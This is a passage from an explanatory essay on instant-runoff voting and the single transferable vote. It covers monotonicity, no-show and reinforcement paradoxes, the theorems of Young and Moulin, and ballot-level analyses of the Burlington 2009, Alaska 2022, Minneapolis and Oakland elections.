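A recount could produce the second set. Suppose officials first report 47 votes for R, 27 for C and 26 for L and declare C elected, and a recount then finds that ten of R's ballots belong to L. R would now win the seat with ten fewer votes. Miller expects that such an announcement would cause consternation and perhaps demands for a different system.

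FairVote reasonably objects that examples like these rely on large changes in voters' rankings. In its own illustration, Andrea loses after ten voters switch their first choice from Belinda to Andrea, whom they had ranked last, skipping over their second choice. Such jumps are probably rare, and the Perth ballots support this.

But smaller changes in voters' rankings can produce the same totals. In the 100-voter election, suppose ten voters who ranked L, C, R now put C first, and ten who ranked C, R, L now put R first. L again has 26 first choices, C 27 and R 47, and C again wins by 53 to 47. This doesn't meet the strict definition of upward failure, because C has also passed L on ten ballots. Still, R has lost the seat after moving up on ten ballots and down on none, and no voter has switched their first choice from L to R.

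### Whether the extra votes are to blame

FairVote also disputes the usual description of the paradox. It argues that the votes Andrea gains do her no harm, and that she loses because Belinda's support has fallen, which leaves Andrea facing a stronger opponent. The arithmetic supports this, because if the ten voters who moved from L to R had not voted, L would still have dropped out and C would still have beaten R, by 53 to 37.

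Extra ballots that rank R first can never hurt R under IRV. They count for R in every round and don't change any other candidate's total, so the other candidates are eliminated in the same order and R does at least as well in the last round. Such ballots can't hurt R under FPTP either.

The guarantee is of limited use to a candidate whose new supporters come from a rival, as they often must when few people are left to persuade. R could take votes from anybody without risk under FPTP, but under IRV R could lose if L becomes too weak. R faces that risk even if, as the objection holds, L's decline is the real cause of the loss.

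In *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), two of whom work for FairVote, defend the failure as an acceptable consequence of a principle. They call one candidate minor relative to another if the count places the first lower. They argue that supporters of a minor candidate should help to choose between the major ones, but that supporters of one major candidate need not have a say between two others. They compare this to a party primary in which outsiders have no vote.

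This explains what happens to R. While L is ahead of C, IRV never uses L's supporters' preference for C over R. Once L falls behind C, L becomes a minor candidate, and the votes of L's 26 remaining supporters all go to C. Hyman and colleagues are right that a rule must sometimes behave like this if it uses the lower preferences of minor candidates' supporters but ignores those of major candidates' supporters.

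It is less convincing as a defence. Whether L counts as major depends only on whether L is ahead of C, and one vote can decide that. The 26 voters belong to the same group and hold the same opinions about C and R in both counts. Freedom of association might justify excluding them from a choice within another party, but it is hard to see why their right to be heard should depend on how ten other people voted.

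It is also unclear who is harmed when an election is vulnerable to upward failure. McCune and Graham-Squire observe that the winner has benefited. If anyone has a complaint, it is the loser who would have won if the winner had been more popular. In Perth that is Barrett, who could have won the seat by persuading 151 of Leitch's supporters to back Coates. She has a simpler complaint based on the votes actually cast, because 2,353 voters preferred her to Coates and only 1,858 preferred Coates to her.

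## When voters do better by not voting

Ten of L's supporters can make R lose the 100-voter election either by moving R to the top of their ballots or by staying at home. If ten of the 36 voters who rank L, C, R stay at home, L has 26 first choices, C has 27 and R has 37. L drops out, L's ballots go to C, and C beats R by 53 to 37. The ten absentees prefer C to R, so they do better by not voting than by voting sincerely.

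A no-show failure occurs when voters would have done better by not voting. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters credit its discovery to Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams, who showed in 1983 that instant-runoff voting (IRV) allows it. Some of Sarah Palin's supporters would have done better by not voting in Alaska's 2022 special election. McCune and Graham-Squire point out that it is harder to say who has done better when there are several seats to fill, because voters may have to compare whole sets of winners.

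No-show failure and upward monotonicity failure both put L behind C, but upward failure happens when some voters change their rankings, and no-show failure when some voters stay home. C would win if anywhere from 10 to 25 of L's supporters stayed home, but only if 10, 11 or 12 switched to R, because each switcher gives R an extra vote in the last round.

No-show failure also needs less support for the plurality loser, who must have more than a sixth of the first choices instead of more than a quarter. As before, X wins, Y loses the last round and Z drops out first, with x, y and z of the n first choices. The absentees must bring Y below z votes, so Z can finish with at most 2z, and Z beats X only if x is less than 2z. Because X beat Y in the original count, y is less than x + z, and therefore less than 3z. The total, n = x + y + z, is then less than 6z.

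For example, suppose 45 voters rank Y, Z, X, 35 rank X first and 20 rank Z, X, Y. Under instant-runoff voting, Z is eliminated and X beats Y by 55 to 45. If 26 of Y's supporters stay at home, Y is eliminated with 19 votes and Z, their second choice, beats X by 39 to 35. Upward failure is impossible here because Z has only 20 first choices.

Staying at home is a poor tactic, though, because it takes ten of L's supporters to elect C that way and only five if they rank C first. A more realistic worry is that turnout changes for ordinary reasons. If ten of L's supporters had planned to stay at home and L's campaign persuaded them to vote, the campaign would have made R win instead of C.

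### Leaving out second choices

Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, calls the no-show paradox an extreme version of the truncation paradox, in which a voter does better by ranking only some of the candidates. Under IRV with three candidates, a voter cannot gain by leaving out a second choice, because it counts only in the last round, where it supports the remaining candidate the voter prefers.

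With four candidates, voters can do better by leaving later preferences off their ballots. Suppose ten of L's 36 supporters prefer a fourth candidate, F, and rank F, L, C, R. F is eliminated first, the ten ballots go to L, and the count continues as before until R wins. If the ten had ranked only F, their ballots would have been exhausted, L would have been eliminated with 26 votes to C's 27, and C, whom they prefer to R, would have won. This is consistent with later-no-harm, because ranking L second harmed C, whom the ten ranked below L, and not F, who loses either way.

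### Many candidates on a line

Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, simulated elections on a left-right line and checked each for a group of voters who could gain by not voting. With nine candidates, as many as 95 percent of the elections had such a group.

Voters at the ends of the line often cause the failure. Suppose five candidates are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and 3 wins after 2 is eliminated early. If enough voters on the far left stay at home, 1 may be eliminated before 2, and 1's remaining votes may go to 2. Candidate 2 can then outlast 3 and win, which the absent voters prefer to a win for 3.

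The 95 percent figure is probably far too high for public elections. In one of the two models that produced it, Mohsin spaced the candidates evenly and placed the voters at random, which gives every candidate a similar number of first choices. A few ballots can then change the order of elimination. In a real election with nine candidates, several usually have very little support.

When voters and candidates are arranged on a line, no-show failures cannot occur under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner and some voters who prefer Y to X stay at home. X then beats Y by more than before, so Y cannot be the new Condorcet winner. Ties aside, there is always a Condorcet winner on a line, so the rule elects someone other than Y.

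### Ballots that help the candidate they rank last

Run in reverse, the no-show example starts with 90 ballots and C as the winner. Ten more people then vote, all ranking the candidates L, C, R, and R wins even though all ten put R last. In *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, McCune and Wilson (2024) say that an election has this paradox if adding some number of identical ballots that rank a losing candidate last would make that candidate win. They distinguish it from a no-show failure, which requires removing ballots that voters actually cast. The paradox cannot occur under first-past-the-post (FPTP), because a ballot that ranks a candidate last gives that candidate no votes.

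One of their cases is the 2021 Minneapolis council race described earlier, in which Cam Gordon was eliminated 79 votes behind Robin Worlobah, who then beat Yusra Arab. If 80 more people had voted and ranked Gordon first, Worlobah second and Arab last, Worlobah would have been eliminated instead, and Arab would have beaten Gordon.

With three candidates, the paradox can occur only if the IRV winner, X, is not the candidate with the most first choices, Y. The extra ballots must rank the third candidate, Z, first, then X, then Y, and there must be enough of them to lift Z just above X in first choices. If everyone ranks all three candidates, these ballots elect Y whenever Y has more than twice as many first choices as there are ballots ranking X first, Z second and Y third.

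That condition does not require Z to have much support. Suppose Y has 49 first choices, X has 48 and Z has 3, all of X's supporters rank Y second, and all of Z's rank X second. X wins by 51 to 49. Now add 46 ballots that rank Z, X, Y. Z has 49 votes, X is eliminated with 48, and Y beats Z by 97 to 49. Z can start out very weak because the definition does not limit how many ballots may be added. The other failures change or remove existing ballots, so Z needs substantial support from the start.

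McCune and Wilson looked for the paradox in 361 IRV elections in the United States, in Scotland and at the American Psychological Association, running each count until three candidates were left. They compared their results with earlier searches of the same elections:

| Failure | Elections out of 361 |
|---|---|
| Negative participation paradox | 12 |
| Upward monotonicity failure | 5 |
| Downward monotonicity failure | 3 |
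| No-show failure | 2 |

The paradox was therefore two to six times as common as the better-known failures. It occurred in 12 of the 26 elections in which IRV and FPTP would have chosen different winners.

These figures overstate the practical problem. In a 2023 race in another Minneapolis ward, Terry White had 668 votes when three candidates remained. Producing the paradox would have taken at least 2,924 more voters who ranked White first and Soren Stevenson last, in a race where 7,899 people voted. McCune and Wilson accept that thousands of such voters probably do not exist. In five of the twelve elections, however, extra ballots equal to about 2 percent or less of those cast would have been enough to produce the paradox.

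### Winning both districts and losing the election

Under IRV, a candidate can also win in each of two districts and lose when officials count all the ballots together. Suppose the 100 voters live in two districts, with the same ballots as before:

| District | L first | C first | R first | Drops out | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 13 | 14 | 25 | L | C beats R by 27 to 25 |
| West | 23 | 13 | 12 | R | C beats L by 25 to 23 |
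| Both together | 36 | 27 | 37 | C | R beats L by 51 to 49 |

A rule satisfies reinforcement if a candidate who wins in two separate groups of voters always wins in the combined group. FPTP satisfies it, since a candidate with the most votes in each group has the most votes overall. IRV can violate it, but only when the candidates are eliminated in different orders in the two groups, because if the order is the same, each round's combined totals are the sums of the two groups' totals. In the example, L is last in the east and R is last in the west, but C is last overall.

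McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, work out when some division of the ballots into two groups would let a losing candidate win both. For a large electorate in which everyone ranks all three candidates, their conditions amount to the following, with X, Y and Z as before:

- **Y can win both groups** if fewer than half of all voters rank Y last, and Y's total in the last round is greater than X's number of first choices.
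- **Z can win both groups** if fewer than half of all voters rank Z last and Z has more than a quarter of the first choices. In addition, Z must have more votes than X's first choices after receiving Y's ballots that rank Z second, and more than Y's first choices after receiving X's ballots that rank Z second.

The requirement about last places is needed because whoever wins a group by IRV either has an outright majority there or beats somebody in the last round. Either way, most voters in the group do not rank the winner last. If that holds in both groups, it holds overall. In the 100-voter election, C meets all the conditions, but 51 voters rank L last, so no division of the ballots lets L win both groups.

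Vulnerability in this sense is common. If every way of distributing the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely, 24.9 percent of three-candidate elections are vulnerable. In simulations that placed voters and candidates on a line, with most of them near the center, the figure was 16.6 percent. McCune and Wilson also examined 416 real IRV elections, again reducing each to three candidates, and found that 103 of them (24.8 percent) were vulnerable. Y could win both groups in all 103, and Z could also do so in 30.

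Most of these divisions mean little, because they can sort voters in any way. In a 2023 Minneapolis council race, Katie Cashman led on first choices and would have beaten each rival head to head. Her main rival, Scott Graham, could still win both groups, but only if one group contained nearly all of the 68 people who ranked the third candidate first and Graham second, and the other contained nearly all of the 185 who ranked that candidate first and Cashman second.

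When McCune and Wilson allowed only divisions that kept precincts whole, the paradox appeared in 9 of 304 American elections, or 3 percent. Even then, the precincts in a group often had no obvious connection. One of the clearer cases was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where Nick Resnick won in the two northernmost precincts of his district and also in the rest of the district, but lost the seat.

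The failure also affects how officials count. Under FPTP, each precinct can report one total for each candidate, and officials add the totals. Under IRV, first-choice totals are not enough, so a central office needs either the ballots or the number of voters who cast each ranking.

### Young's theorem

H. P. Young proved in 1975 that, under three modest conditions, only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. A scoring rule, such as FPTP or the Borda count, gives candidates a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. The conditions are that the rule treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike, and lets a large enough group of like-minded voters outweigh any fixed number of others.

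Scoring rules also avoid no-show failures. A ballot never gives a candidate more points than one ranked higher, so voting cannot help a candidate overtake one the voter prefers.

IRV is not a scoring rule, so no version of it that keeps the eliminations and meets Young's conditions can satisfy reinforcement. Switching to a Condorcet method would not help either, because every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates reinforcement, as Young observed in 1974.

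### Moulin's theorem

Condorcet methods do better at avoiding no-show failures when there are only three candidates. Maximin, a Condorcet method, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. With three candidates and a fixed order for breaking ties, it never has these failures. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists has no-show failures.

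A later proof reduced the number of voters to 21, and Brandt and colleagues reduced it to 12. They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and turned its output into an argument that people can check by hand. It starts with ten voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 3 | B | D | C | A |
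| 3 | C | A | B | D |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |

Suppose a rule always elects the Condorcet winner and never has a no-show failure. The table stays the same if A swaps names with D and B swaps names with C, so it is enough to show that neither A nor B can win. The same argument with the names swapped then rules out D and C.

1. Assume A or B wins, and add two voters who rank A, B, C, D. Voting must not give them a worse result, so A or B still wins.
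2. If A wins, remove two voters who rank B, D, C, A. A is their last choice, so A must also win without them. Then add a voter who ranks A, C, D, B. A must still win, but C now beats every rival by 6 to 5, a contradiction.
3. If B wins after step 1, remove one voter who ranks D, C, A, B. B must still win. Then remove two voters who rank C, A, B, D. The winner must now be B or D, because they would have gained by staying at home if A or C won without them.
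4. If that winner is B, add two voters who rank B, A, D, C. B must still win, but A now beats every rival. If it is D, remove one voter who ranks A, B, C, D and add three who rank D, C, B, A. D must still win, but B now beats every rival.

Every path ends in a contradiction, and no step uses more than 12 voters. The proof also works with more than four candidates, since every voter can rank the extra ones below these four. Brandt and colleagues also showed that, with four candidates, 12 is the smallest number of voters for which the result holds. Their program built a rule for up to 11 voters, stored as a table with more than 1.2 million entries, that always elects the Condorcet winner and has no no-show failures.

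Moulin's theorem proves that every Condorcet method fails on some set of ballots, but it does not establish how often, so it does not show that Condorcet methods are as prone to failure as IRV. By the argument above for candidates on a line, a Condorcet method can fail only if there is no Condorcet winner before the absentees leave or none after. IRV can fail even when there is a Condorcet winner both times, as the 100-voter election shows.

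IRV has one advantage over Condorcet methods here. As described earlier, extra ballots ranking a candidate first never hurt that candidate under IRV. Duddy (2014), in *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes*, proved that when there are at least four candidates and voters may rank candidates equally, every Condorcet method sometimes makes a candidate lose because of a ballot that ranks that candidate first. Under the same conditions, every Condorcet method also sometimes elects a candidate because of a ballot that ranks that candidate last, which can happen under IRV too.

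## Burlington 2009 and Alaska 2022 counted ballot by ballot

The best-known failures of instant-runoff voting (IRV) come from two American elections, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, and the August 2022 race for Alaska's seat in the US House. In each, a center squeeze eliminated the Condorcet winner. Official IRV reports do not show this, because they include second choices only for candidates who drop out. But Burlington and Alaska released records of every ballot, so anyone can work out the head-to-head results or rerun the count with some votes changed.

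### Burlington's election for mayor

Burlington adopted IRV for mayoral elections in 2005 and first used it in 2006, when Bob Kiss of the Vermont Progressive Party won. When Kiss ran again in March 2009, his main opponents were Republican city council president Kurt Wright, Democratic councillor Andy Montroll and independent Dan Smith.

| Candidate | First choices | Three candidates left | Last round |
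|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Wright | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Bob Kiss | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Andy Montroll | 2,063 | 2,554 | – |
| Dan Smith | 1,306 | – | – |

The write-ins, Smith and the Green candidate James Simpson were eliminated together because their combined total was smaller than Montroll's. Montroll was then last, 427 votes behind Kiss. When he was eliminated, 1,332 of his ballots went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, which put Kiss ahead. In total, 606 ballots ranked neither finalist, so Kiss won with 51.5 percent of the ballots still in the count and 48.0 percent of all ballots.

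Head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476, Wright by 4,597 to 3,664, Smith by 4,570 to 2,997 and Simpson by 6,262 to 591. On the same ballots, Wright wins under first-past-the-post (FPTP), Kiss under IRV and Montroll under any Condorcet method.

Subtracting the totals at the three-candidate stage from the head-to-head totals shows how each candidate's supporters ranked the other two:

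| First choice of the three | Ranked neither rival | Wright next | Kiss next | Montroll next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 1,289 | – | 495 | 1,510 | 3,294 |
| Kiss | 568 | 370 | – | 2,043 | 2,981 |
| Montroll | 455 | 767 | 1,332 | – | 2,554 |

If all of Burlington's voters had placed the three candidates on a single left-right line with Montroll in the middle, nobody would have ranked him last. Only 865 (13 percent) of the 6,517 ballots that ranked at least two of the three did. The line therefore describes this electorate fairly well, and Montroll was in the same position as C in the 100-voter election.

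Wright was the spoiler, since Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 588 votes if Wright had not been on the ballot. The 1,510 people who ranked Wright, then Montroll, then Kiss got their last choice. If 371 of them had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated with 2,923 votes, behind Montroll with 2,925 and Kiss with 2,981, and Montroll would then have beaten Kiss.

### How Kiss could have lost by gaining votes

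Montroll meets Miller's condition for upward monotonicity failure, since he had 28.9 percent when three candidates remained and would have beaten Kiss head-to-head. But more than a quarter of these voters ranked only one of the three, so the failure is worth checking on the ballots themselves.

Suppose 750 of Wright's supporters, the 495 whose next choice was Kiss and 255 who ranked only Wright, had instead ranked Kiss first and Wright second. Kiss would have had 3,731 votes, Montroll 2,554 and Wright 2,544. Wright would have been eliminated by ten votes, and 1,510 of his remaining ballots would have gone to Montroll and none to Kiss. Montroll would have beaten Kiss 4,064 to 3,731.

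With switchers drawn in the same way, Kiss would have lost the election for any number of them from 741 to 1,082. He would have tied with Montroll at 1,083 and won with any more than that.

The Burlington election did not have a no-show failure. Of the 1,510 voters who ranked Wright first and preferred Montroll to Kiss, at least 741 would have had to stay at home for Wright to be eliminated. Without their votes in the last round, Montroll would have lost to Kiss by 3,323 to 3,476. Voters who ranked only Wright could have elected Montroll by staying at home, but their ballots do not show that they preferred him to Kiss.

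### Burlington drops IRV and takes it back

In March 2010, Burlington repealed IRV by 3,972 votes to 3,669 and went back to a rule under which a candidate with more than 40 percent wins and otherwise the top two meet in a second round. Under that rule, Wright and Kiss would have reached the second round in 2009, and Kiss would have won it if the same people had voted the same way, so the repeal did not help a candidate in Montroll's position.

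A local columnist treated the repeal vote as a referendum on Kiss, who had become unpopular, partly because of a scandal over the city's telecommunications company. Kiss disputed this, and the people who gathered the signatures said their target was IRV itself. Repeal won a majority in only two of the seven wards, both Wright strongholds. Wright's supporters may have been the most aggrieved, but they had the weaker complaint, since Wright would have lost to either of the other two head-to-head.

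Burlington voted 8,914 to 4,918 in March 2021 to use IRV for city council elections. In March 2023 voters restored it for mayoral elections, and the city first used IRV under the expanded rules in March 2024.

### Alaska's special election

Alaska held a special election on August 16, 2022, to replace Congressman Don Young, who had died that year. It was the first statewide election under the system that Alaskans had adopted in 2020, in which all candidates appear on a single primary ballot and the top four advance to an IRV general election. One of the four, the independent Al Gross, withdrew, leaving the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin.

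Clelland and two other mathematicians tabulated the state's ballot records independently and got the same numbers, according to Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*. Leaving out write-ins, and treating a ballot that ranks two candidates as if it ranked the third one last, the profile has nine lines:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
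|---|---|---|---|
| 27,053 | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 15,467 | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
| 11,290 | Begich | – | – |
| 34,049 | Palin | Begich | Peltola |
| 3,652 | Palin | Peltola | Begich |
| 21,272 | Palin | – | – |
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 4,645 | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
| 23,747 | Peltola | – | – |

Peltola had 75,799 first choices, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and 27,053 of his ballots transferred to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. Peltola won 91,266 to 86,026.

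The count never used the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's supporters. With those choices included, Begich beats Peltola head to head by 87,859 to 79,451, because 34,049 of Palin's supporters ranked him second and only 3,652 ranked Peltola second. He beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, because Peltola's supporters overwhelmingly preferred him to Palin. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, and Palin, who lost to both, was the Condorcet loser.

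Alaska's electorate fits a left-right line even better than Burlington's, with Begich in the middle. Of the 132,273 people who ranked more than one candidate, only 8,297 (about 6 percent) put Begich last.

Short ballots do not undermine these results much. The 21,272 people who ranked only Palin were not counted in the comparison between Begich and Peltola. About 70 percent of them would have had to prefer Peltola for her to beat Begich, but over 90 percent of Palin's supporters who ranked a second candidate chose Begich. Peltola's win over Palin is a little less secure. If the 11,290 people who ranked only Begich had split like his other supporters, Palin would have gained a net 3,100 votes or so, and Peltola would still have won by about 2,200.

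Clelland points out that Peltola's final total was 48.4 percent of the 188,582 first-round ballots, so IRV did not give her a majority of everyone who voted. Begich would also have fallen short of a majority against Peltola, with 46.6 percent.

### Three changes to the Alaska ballots

*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* uses the ballot profile to test what would have happened if Palin had not run, if Peltola had had more support, or if fewer of Palin's supporters had voted. Begich wins in each case.

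| Change | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53,810 | 58,973 | 75,799 | Peltola beats Palin by 91,266 to 86,026 |
| Palin removed from every ballot | 87,859 | – | 79,451 | Begich wins at once |
| 6,000 Palin-only voters rank Peltola first and Palin second | 53,810 | 52,973 | 81,799 | Begich beats Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451 |
| 6,000 voters who rank Palin, Begich, Peltola stay at home | 53,810 | 52,973 | 75,799 | Begich beats Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451 |

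Palin was a spoiler under the definition used here, because removing her changes the winner. Removing Begich instead would leave Peltola the winner, because Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated first anyway.

The second is an upward monotonicity failure, because Peltola moves up on 6,000 ballots and down on none, yet loses the seat. Begich had 28.5 percent of first choices and would have beaten Peltola head to head, so Miller's condition correctly predicts the failure, even though nearly a third of the ballots rank only one candidate.

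If between 5,164 and 8,407 of the people who ranked only Palin had switched to Peltola, and no one else had switched, Peltola would have lost to Begich. With fewer switchers, Palin would still have finished ahead of Begich, and with more, Peltola would have beaten Begich too. Winning over Palin's supporters could therefore have hurt Peltola, while winning over as many of Begich's could not. But such a swing was not very likely, because only 3,652 of Palin's supporters ranked Peltola second. At least 1,512 of the switchers would have had to come from those who ranked her last or not at all.

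The third change demonstrates a no-show failure. The 6,000 voters who stay home in it prefer Begich to Peltola, yet by voting they helped to elect Peltola. The range is again 5,164 to 8,407, because a voter who stays home takes one vote from Begich in the last round, which has the same effect on the margin as a switcher adding one to Peltola. Judging by the ballot data available in 2022, this was the first no-show failure in an American IRV election.

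Palin's supporters had a much easier way to elect Begich. If 2,582 of the 34,049 who ranked him second had ranked him first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and he would have won by the full 8,408 votes. Clelland observes that voters often hear they can safely rank a favourite first, because their second choice will count if the favourite is eliminated. Those 34,049 second choices never counted, because Palin reached the final round.

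### What primaries and other rules would have done

Palin called the system "crazy" after her defeat, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called it a scam to rig elections. Judging by the ballots, Palin has little reason to complain. She trailed Peltola on first choices and lost to each opponent head to head, so she would also have lost under FPTP, a two-round system with the same voters, or any Condorcet method. Begich has a stronger complaint, but he came third and would have lost under FPTP too, with Palin acting as a spoiler as she did under IRV.

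The usual alternative to IRV in the United States is FPTP with party primaries, the system Alaska abolished in its 2020 reform. If the 112,783 people who ranked a Republican first had voted in a Republican primary between Palin and Begich, Palin would have won by 58,973 to 53,810. She would then have lost the general election to Peltola by 91,266 to 86,026, as she did in the last round under IRV. This is only a rough guide, because a primary has a smaller and often more committed electorate. Palin's lead was less than five points, so Begich might have won the nomination and then the seat. But the old system would probably have elected Peltola too.

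Begich would have done better under some rules outside this family. Clelland modelled approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. Begich would have overtaken Peltola if, in every group of voters, a little over a third of those who ranked a second candidate had voted for that candidate as well as their first choice. People tend to vote for few candidates in the Fargo and St. Louis city elections that use approval voting, so Clelland thinks Peltola would probably still have won. She finds that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which people score the candidates from 0 to 5 and, of the two with the highest totals, the one scored higher on more ballots wins.

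### Whether Wright and Palin were spoilers

FairVote denies that Wright and Palin were spoilers, because it reserves the word for vote-splitting that lets a minority bloc win. It argues that the claims about Burlington and Alaska show only that the winner depends on who runs and that the result would change if some people voted differently, which is true of any electoral system.

Under a Condorcet method, Montroll would have won with or without Wright, and Begich with or without Palin, because removing a loser does not affect a Condorcet winner's other contests. FairVote is right that removing a loser can change the winner under any ranked system, but some systems would have avoided this in these two elections. Any rule allows a different winner if people vote differently, but the complaint about Peltola and Kiss is that they would have lost because people ranked them higher.

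FairVote's main argument about Alaska is that Palin did not split the Republican vote, because many of Begich's supporters (29 percent) ranked Peltola second, while 50 percent ranked Palin second. This is a good explanation of why Palin lost to Peltola, and a good answer to the claim that Begich cost Palin the seat. But whether Palin cost Begich the seat depends on Palin's supporters, who were far more united. Of those who ranked a second candidate, 34,049 chose Begich and 3,652 chose Peltola.

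FairVote adds that IRV elected the candidate with the strongest first-choice and backup support among those on the ballot. That is true only if backup support means just the second choices used in the count. If all second choices are included, Begich was the first or second choice of 135,266 voters, Peltola of 94,918 and Palin of 90,671. In Burlington, when three candidates remained, Montroll was the first or second choice of 6,107 voters, Kiss of 4,808 and Wright of 4,431.

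A better defence of instant-runoff voting than disputing the word "spoiler" is that Palin and Wright were serious contenders. Palin had 31 percent of first choices, and Wright led Burlington's first round, so first choices gave no reasonable grounds for asking him to withdraw in favour of Montroll. FairVote suggests that such competition should have consequences. Still, voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third got their last choice of the three because Palin ran.

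### The November rematch and after

Peltola, Palin and Begich ran against each other again in the regular election of November 2022, along with a Libertarian. Peltola received about 49 percent of first choices, Palin about 26 and Begich about 23, and Peltola beat Palin in the final round by about 55 to 45. FairVote cites Peltola's larger lead as evidence that the August result was sound.

The rematch is weak evidence about August. Peltola was the sitting member by then, and many people who had not voted in the special election voted in this one. Her gains suggest that Alaskans were content with her, but we cannot infer from them whether the August voters preferred her to Begich, which the August ballots show directly.

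The upward failure that was possible in August was not possible in November. Palin's lead over Begich was again small, so Peltola could have pushed Palin into third place by taking two or three points from her, but that would have given Peltola an outright majority.

Begich won the seat from Peltola in 2024, when Palin was not a candidate, and kept it in 2026. These results are consistent with the view that he already had broad support in 2022, but the 2024 election coincided with a presidential contest, and voters' views may have changed in the intervening two years.

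### Minneapolis and Oakland

In two other American elections, the winner would also have lost head to head to the candidate who finished third, but there was no Condorcet winner for IRV to eliminate. One is the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 council race described earlier, where Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab after Cam Gordon was eliminated. Gordon would have beaten Worlobah head to head but lost to Arab.

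Arab was a spoiler, because Gordon would have beaten Worlobah without her. In a cycle like this, any rule that lets the majority decide between two candidates produces a spoiler. If Arab had won, Gordon would have been the spoiler, because Worlobah beats Arab. If Gordon had won, Worlobah would have been the spoiler, because Arab beats Gordon. It is hard to blame IRV or FPTP for a spoiler that no such rule could have avoided.

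The Minneapolis ballots also meet the condition for upward failure, though short ballots complicate this. Gordon had 31 percent of the votes when three candidates remained, and a majority preferred him to the winner.

The other case is the 2022 election for the District 4 seat on Oakland's school board. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beats Nick Resnick, Resnick beats Pecolia Manigo, and Manigo beats Hutchinson. Officials first certified Resnick as the winner, after a count in which Hutchinson dropped out first and Resnick beat Manigo. They then found that their software had mishandled ballots with a blank first column. The correction affected a small number of ballots, but in the new count Manigo dropped out first and Hutchinson beat Resnick.

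Manigo could complain that a majority preferred her to Hutchinson, but if she had won, Resnick could have made the same complaint about her. No one could have made that complaint if Begich or Montroll had won, because no majority preferred another candidate to either of them.

### Alaska's votes on repeal

Alaskans adopted their system in November 2020 by 174,032 votes to 170,251. The first attempt to repeal it reached the ballot in 2024 and failed by 743 votes, less than a quarter of a percentage point, after a recount that the Alaska Republican Party requested. The final tally was 160,973 against repeal and 160,230 in favor, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office (*Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*, 2024).

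Opponents tried again in November 2026. Bohrer (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries, ranked* that they had the support of President Donald Trump, who has attacked the system for years, and that Elon Musk was among their donors. Supporters of the system argued that it gives voters more choice and has moderated the state legislature, where bipartisan coalitions have governed in recent years.

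Neither vote was only on the counting rule. The 2026 measure would also have brought back party primaries and repealed rules on disclosing the sources of political donations, so people's votes may not have matched their views of IRV. The results are therefore a poor guide to what Alaskans thought of Begich's elimination in 2022, which hurt a Republican in a state where Republicans led the repeal campaign.

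Percival reported that repeal was losing by 18,655 votes as of the November 13 count. Huang put the final result at 54 percent to 46, the widest margin of the three votes on the system, and the state certified the election on November 23.

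## How the single transferable vote behaves with several seats

Burlington and Alaska each had one seat to fill, so most voters could not have the representative they ranked first. The single transferable vote (STV) divides several seats among groups of voters by setting a quota, a number of votes that guarantees a seat. The quota makes the results proportional but also causes failures that cannot happen with only one seat.

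### The quota and the surplus

Scottish council elections use the Droop quota, named after the nineteenth-century English lawyer H. R. Droop. With n valid ballots and S seats, the quota is n/(S + 1), rounded down, plus one. This is the smallest whole number of votes that no more than S candidates can reach. With 100 voters and two seats the quota is 34, because three candidates with 34 votes each would need 102 ballots. With one seat the quota is a bare majority, as under instant-runoff voting (IRV).

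The Scottish count goes as follows:

1. A candidate who reaches the quota q wins a seat. If that candidate has a votes, the surplus is a − q, and each of the candidate's ballots moves to its next available choice with (a − q)/a of its value.
2. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those ballots move on at their current value.
3. The count ends when every seat has a winner. If only as many candidates remain as there are seats left, they all win, even without a quota.

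A ballot skips any candidate who has already won or dropped out.

### The same ballots with one, two and three seats

McCune and Graham-Squire illustrate the count with 501 voters, many of whom leave some candidates out:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | A | B | – | – |
| 41 | A | B | C | D |
| 60 | A | C | D | – |
| 15 | A | D | – | – |
| 73 | B | C | A | – |
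| 51 | B | A | D | C |
| 19 | B | D | C | A |
| 57 | C | A | – | – |
| 12 | C | B | A | D |
| 40 | C | D | B | A |
| 8 | D | A | C | – |
| 47 | D | C | B | – |
| 59 | D | B | – | – |

With one seat, the quota is 251. C has the fewest first choices and drops out, leaving A with 192 votes, B with 155 and D with 154. D then drops out, and B beats A by 301 to 200.

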